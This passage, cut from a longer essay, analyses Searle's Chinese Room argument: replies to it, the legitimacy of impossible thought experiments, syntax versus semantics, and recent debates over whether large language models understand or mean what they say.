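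The reply seems good enough for the first premise, because people who believe in a program can't fairly demand that a sceptic write it. Damper's complaint is more persuasive against the third premise, because readers who imagine different programs may reasonably disagree about whether anything in the room understands. Damper calls this "undersupposing", a term he takes from the philosopher Roy Sorensen. It means that the author of a thought experiment leaves out too much, so readers fill the gaps in different ways and end up arguing about different cases.

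### When an impossible supposition is legitimate

Sorensen does not think strangeness alone disqualifies a thought experiment. As Damper reads him, a critic has to show that the story is impossible, which here probably means logically impossible. The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes was stricter. She accepted thought experiments in physics but argued that far-fetched stories about people and minds produce unreliable intuitions, because they are too remote from reality and leave out too much of the background.

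John Preston, who co-edited a book on the Chinese Room, compares it with Einstein's thought experiment about riding on the front of a beam of light. Riding a light beam is also impossible, but physicists don't reject the thought experiment for that reason. Damper answers that physicists have a sound body of theory to guide them through such cases, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of understanding.

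French's cows help test these views. It makes sense to say that if a cow were as big as the moon, it would collapse into a ball under its own gravity. The mistake would be to drop the condition and conclude that cows are round. Searle can keep the condition in his conclusion that if a program made the room pass the Turing test, running it would still not be enough for understanding. He needs only this conditional conclusion to answer someone who says that running such a program would be enough.

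An impossible supposition is a problem for an argument when it changes something the conclusion depends on. Searle's conclusion depends on what the person would understand. A person who could memorise a million volumes might have a mind so unlike ours that we can't say what he would understand.

Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* describes a related disagreement between John Norton and Tamar Gendler. Norton thinks thought experiments are ordinary arguments decorated with "picturesque particulars". Gendler thinks that imagining a scene can produce intuitions that no list of premises captures. If Norton is right, the room's impossibility matters only if one of the premises depends on the room being possible. If Gendler is right, it also matters whether readers imagine the room accurately. Most people probably picture one man with one book, when the room would need a library and many lifetimes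 of work for each token.

### If only a table could pass

Suppose every program that could pass the Turing test were a lookup table. If the judge could say more than about a hundred words, the table would be too large to store in the universe, so neither a room nor a computer could pass. That would remove both the room Searle's argument needs and strong AI's best example of a machine that understands.

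A logically possible room that used a lookup table would not help Searle much, because many defenders of strong AI would agree that it understands nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the philosopher Georges Rey, whose computational theory of thought doesn't count every system that passes a Turing test as thinking, because it matters how the system produces its replies. Rey also rejects the idea that understanding a language is like using a conversation manual.

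This is also the main difference between Searle's use of logical possibility and Block's. One unintelligent machine was enough to refute the behavioural definition Block was attacking, so he could choose a machine with an obviously stupid mechanism. French criticises him for ignoring that real computers are finite, but their finiteness is irrelevant to whether the definition is correct.

Searle was attacking the claim that at least one program is enough for understanding. To refute it, he has to show that no program is enough, including the best one his opponents can think of, so the failure of one bad program proves little. Searle can ignore the size of the book and the lifespan of the clerk because the room only has to be logically possible, but that possibility gives him no reason to think that all programs lack understanding.

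### If a compact program can pass

The trials with language models suggest that a compact program can pass the Turing test, at least in short versions. If so, the room is possible in principle, and the remaining dispute is about whether the whole system understands.

A compact program has a reusable internal organisation that a table lacks. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) distinguishes how well a system performs from how compact and reusable its internal organisation is. Two systems can perform equally well but be organised differently, and Turing's game tests performance more directly than organisation. But compactness can't be all there is to understanding Chinese, since Levesque's pamphlet for addition is compact and reusable too.

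The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Searle's third premise contains a logical mistake. A clerk may have no taxable assets in Japan, but it doesn't follow that the organisation he works for has none. Searle's version in which the man memorises everything relies on the opposite inference, from the man to a part of him. Copeland replied that this doesn't follow either, because part of a person might do something that the person can't. He imagined fanatical AI researchers who take over part of someone's brain and use it to solve equations without the person knowing. Damper calls this wildly implausible. It is, but that doesn't matter much, because Copeland only needs it to be possible.

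Cole has used a room with two languages to argue that the one who understands need not be the man or the room. In his example, the program answers Chinese questions as one character and Korean questions as another. Each character has its own memories and beliefs, and each denies knowing the other's language. Cole argues that there would be two minds, and that neither could be identical with the man who runs the program. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. It is a good answer to the inference that nothing in the room understands Chinese because the man doesn't. But it doesn't prove that the two minds exist, since a novelist can write two characters with conflicting memories without creating two people.

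Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply merely insist that the system understands. He argued that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand things too, because it can be described as processing information. The comparison is weak, since nobody has found a description on which a stomach answers open-ended questions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes the better objection that defenders of the reply can't say where in the system the understanding is or how to measure it.

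But *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that "our brains are the room". Neurons follow electrochemical rules, and no single neuron understands anything. If a system could understand only when its parts did, people would understand nothing. Searle agrees that brains understand, so he has to identify something that brains have and the room lacks.

*A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer, 2009) finds the same gap. Shaffer accepts that the details of Searle's story could all be true together, but denies that the person's ignorance shows that symbol manipulation is never enough for meaning. He imagines a universe almost exactly like ours, with a law of nature that makes meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of symbol manipulation. A person there could run too simple a program and understand nothing, even though a richer program would have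 produced understanding.

Shaffer is right that one room without understanding doesn't rule out every program. But his example is less helpful to logical strong AI. If meaning emerges only because of a special law, the same program could run without understanding in a universe that lacked the law, so the program alone would not be enough for understanding. The example does support empirical strong AI because, as Shaffer notes, the universe he describes may be ours.

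### If nobody could do the work by hand

No human being could run a large language model alone. Searle can ignore this if his argument needs the room only to be logically possible, but we can fairly ask how anyone knows what a superhuman clerk would understand. Damper compares this question with Thomas Nagel's about what it is like to be a bat. People can answer Nagel's question only by extrapolating from their own experience, which does not work very well.

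The extrapolation seems fairly safe for a man with a book and scratch paper. Anyone can multiply numbers for an hour and confirm that they have learned no Chinese, and another million years of multiplication might not help. The extrapolation is much less safe for a man who holds the whole program in his head, because nobody has ever had such a mind. But Searle needs this second man to answer the systems reply.

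If many people share the work, the argument has only an outsider's impression that a crowd of clerks doesn't amount to a mind, instead of one man's own failure to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes the same change when Searle replaces the paper with water pipes, since he then relies on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand.

Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle's argument depends on intuitions about which things think, and that there can be good reasons to overrule them. Cole tried to weaken these intuitions with a story in which each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they understood English. A reader who sees no understanding in a crowd of clerks could be making the same mistake.

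### Syntax without semantics

In 1984 Searle offered an argument that doesn't mention the room. It uses the linguistic terms "syntax", for the formal rules that govern symbols, and "semantics", for their meaning.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

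An electronic component illustrates the third premise. It produces a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage means "true", the component computes "and", because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If a high voltage means "false", the same component computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false. Nothing in the component determines which description is correct, so the meaning seems to come from the people who use it.

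If the third premise is a logical truth, as Searle thought, limits on the room's storage and speed are irrelevant. Shaffer objects that Searle would then be assuming what he has to prove, since strong AI denies this premise. If the premise needs support, Searle gets it from the room, and the doubts about the systems reply apply again.

*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) suggests a more modest use for the room, as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the person manipulating its symbols does not. It agrees that the person's ignorance doesn't prove that the whole system understands nothing. The challenge is reasonable, but the lack of an explanation so far doesn't prove that none is possible.

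Many critics reply that a computer running a program is more than syntax, because its physical states cause one another. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody, in which recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody exposes a real confusion between a program on paper and a program that a machine is running. But a cook who followed the recipe with sand would not get a cake, and Searle thinks that brains, like flour, contribute something that instructions alone do not supply. He and his critics disagree about whether understanding depends on the material in this way, or whether the right organisation is enough in any material.

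We can test this by imagining the material being replaced gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient called Otto, whose neurons fail one after another. Surgeons install artificial ones, and Searle, in his room, operates them by radio according to a program. Otto behaves exactly as before. If understanding requires biological neurons, Otto must stop understanding at some point while still insisting that he understands. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described this consequence in 1980, writing that you would go on speaking normally but "eventually stop meaning anything by it". That is hard to believe, but rejecting it means relying on an intuition about a case just as far-fetched as the room.

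Other critics accept that syntax alone doesn't determine meaning, but think causal connections can supply what is missing. Externalists hold that a machine's state represents kiwis if it has the right causal connection to real kiwis. A robot could meet this condition more easily than a room that receives only text. Internalists hold that the state represents kiwis because of its connections with other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless", which a text-only system could have. Searle rejects both views because he thinks meaning depends on consciousness.

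Searle later added that simulation is not duplication. Copeland answered with a car's electronic engine controller, which simulates an older mechanical controller and does the same job. Damper points out that the electronic controller needs sensors and other connections to the engine to do that job. A conversation needs only text, so the room can reproduce a native speaker's side of one completely. For Searle, this would reproduce the speaker's words but not the understanding behind them, so the dispute still depends on the third premise.

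### The argument applied to language models

Philosophers and computer scientists now apply these arguments to existing machines. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, concluded that neural networks, like all other computation, "cannot understand anything at all". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, replies to sceptics in general that there is no accepted proof that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, with the possible exception of conscious experience. This doesn't refute Searle, who never denied that a program could simulate what people do. Rapaport comes closer to Turing, concluding that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent.

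*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the room alongside the "octopus test", which Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed in 2020. In their story, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two stranded people, learns the patterns in their messages and starts impersonating one of them. The impersonation fails when the other person asks for help making a weapon to fight off a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, however large it is. Because their octopus fails, their story is closer to French's argument than to Searle's, which assumes that the system succeeds. Better language models are therefore evidence against the prediction that such a system will fail, but not against Searle's argument.

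Several papers discuss whether a model's words mean anything, which is a separate question from whether the model understands them. In *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meanings only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. They accept that the outputs seem meaningful and that readers can gain true beliefs from them. Kim reports an opposing argument by Borg (2025) that a model's words are meaningful because they belong to an existing human practice of using language. Borg still doubts that it makes sense to say the models understand. If Borg is right, the replies from Searle's room could be meaningful Chinese even if nothing in the room understood them.

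*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) uses another thought experiment to argue that models can't tie their words to definite concepts. The experiment resembles the component that computes either "and" or "or". Søgaard (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* He compares five positions that people have defended and prefers a sixth. On this view, language models have both inferential semantics, based on how words relate to each other, and referential semantics, based on how words relate to things. He thinks both internal and external causes ground these meanings. The two papers disagree about what gives a word its meaning, which no Turing test could settle.

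Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might not understand its words. He imagines a person who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. Krzanowski thinks understanding also requires a commitment to the truth of what one says, so that one can be wrong by one's own standards. His example shows that consciousness isn't sufficient for understanding. It is less informative about language models because, unlike the copier, they can answer questions.

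Krzanowski also imagines a model trained on grammatical nonsense. He argues that it would produce fluent nonsense and could not tell it from meaningful text. But such a model would fail a Turing test, so training on meaningful text evidently gives a model something that training on nonsense does not. Searle and his critics disagree about whether that something is understanding.

Kim argues that language models have undermined the picture that made the room persuasive. In that picture, a person follows fixed rules written by someone else, the symbols have no relations to each other, and nothing in the room has any information about what it is processing. Modern models differ in the last two respects. A model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal map of the board. Llama-2 models trained on text represented the locations of places and the dates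 of events, and changing the relevant parts of the network changed the models' answers. Anthropic researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. The most capable model correctly identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions.

Kim therefore replaces the question of whether a system understands with three others: how well it captures the structure of the world, how far it can report on its own states, and whether it is conscious. The Chinese Room scores near zero on the first two and high on the third, because the man inside is conscious. Language models score well on the first and a little on the second, but their score on the third is unknown.

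These distinctions are useful, but Kim's scores apply only to a room with a primitive rule book. The consciousness also belongs to the man, while the systems reply is about the room. If the man works through Llama's weights, he writes down the same numbers the computer would calculate, so any map of the world inside the model will also be on his scratch paper, though he won't recognise it as a map. Anyone who counts such a map as part of understanding in the computer must count it in the room too, unless they can explain why it matters that a person did the arithmetic.
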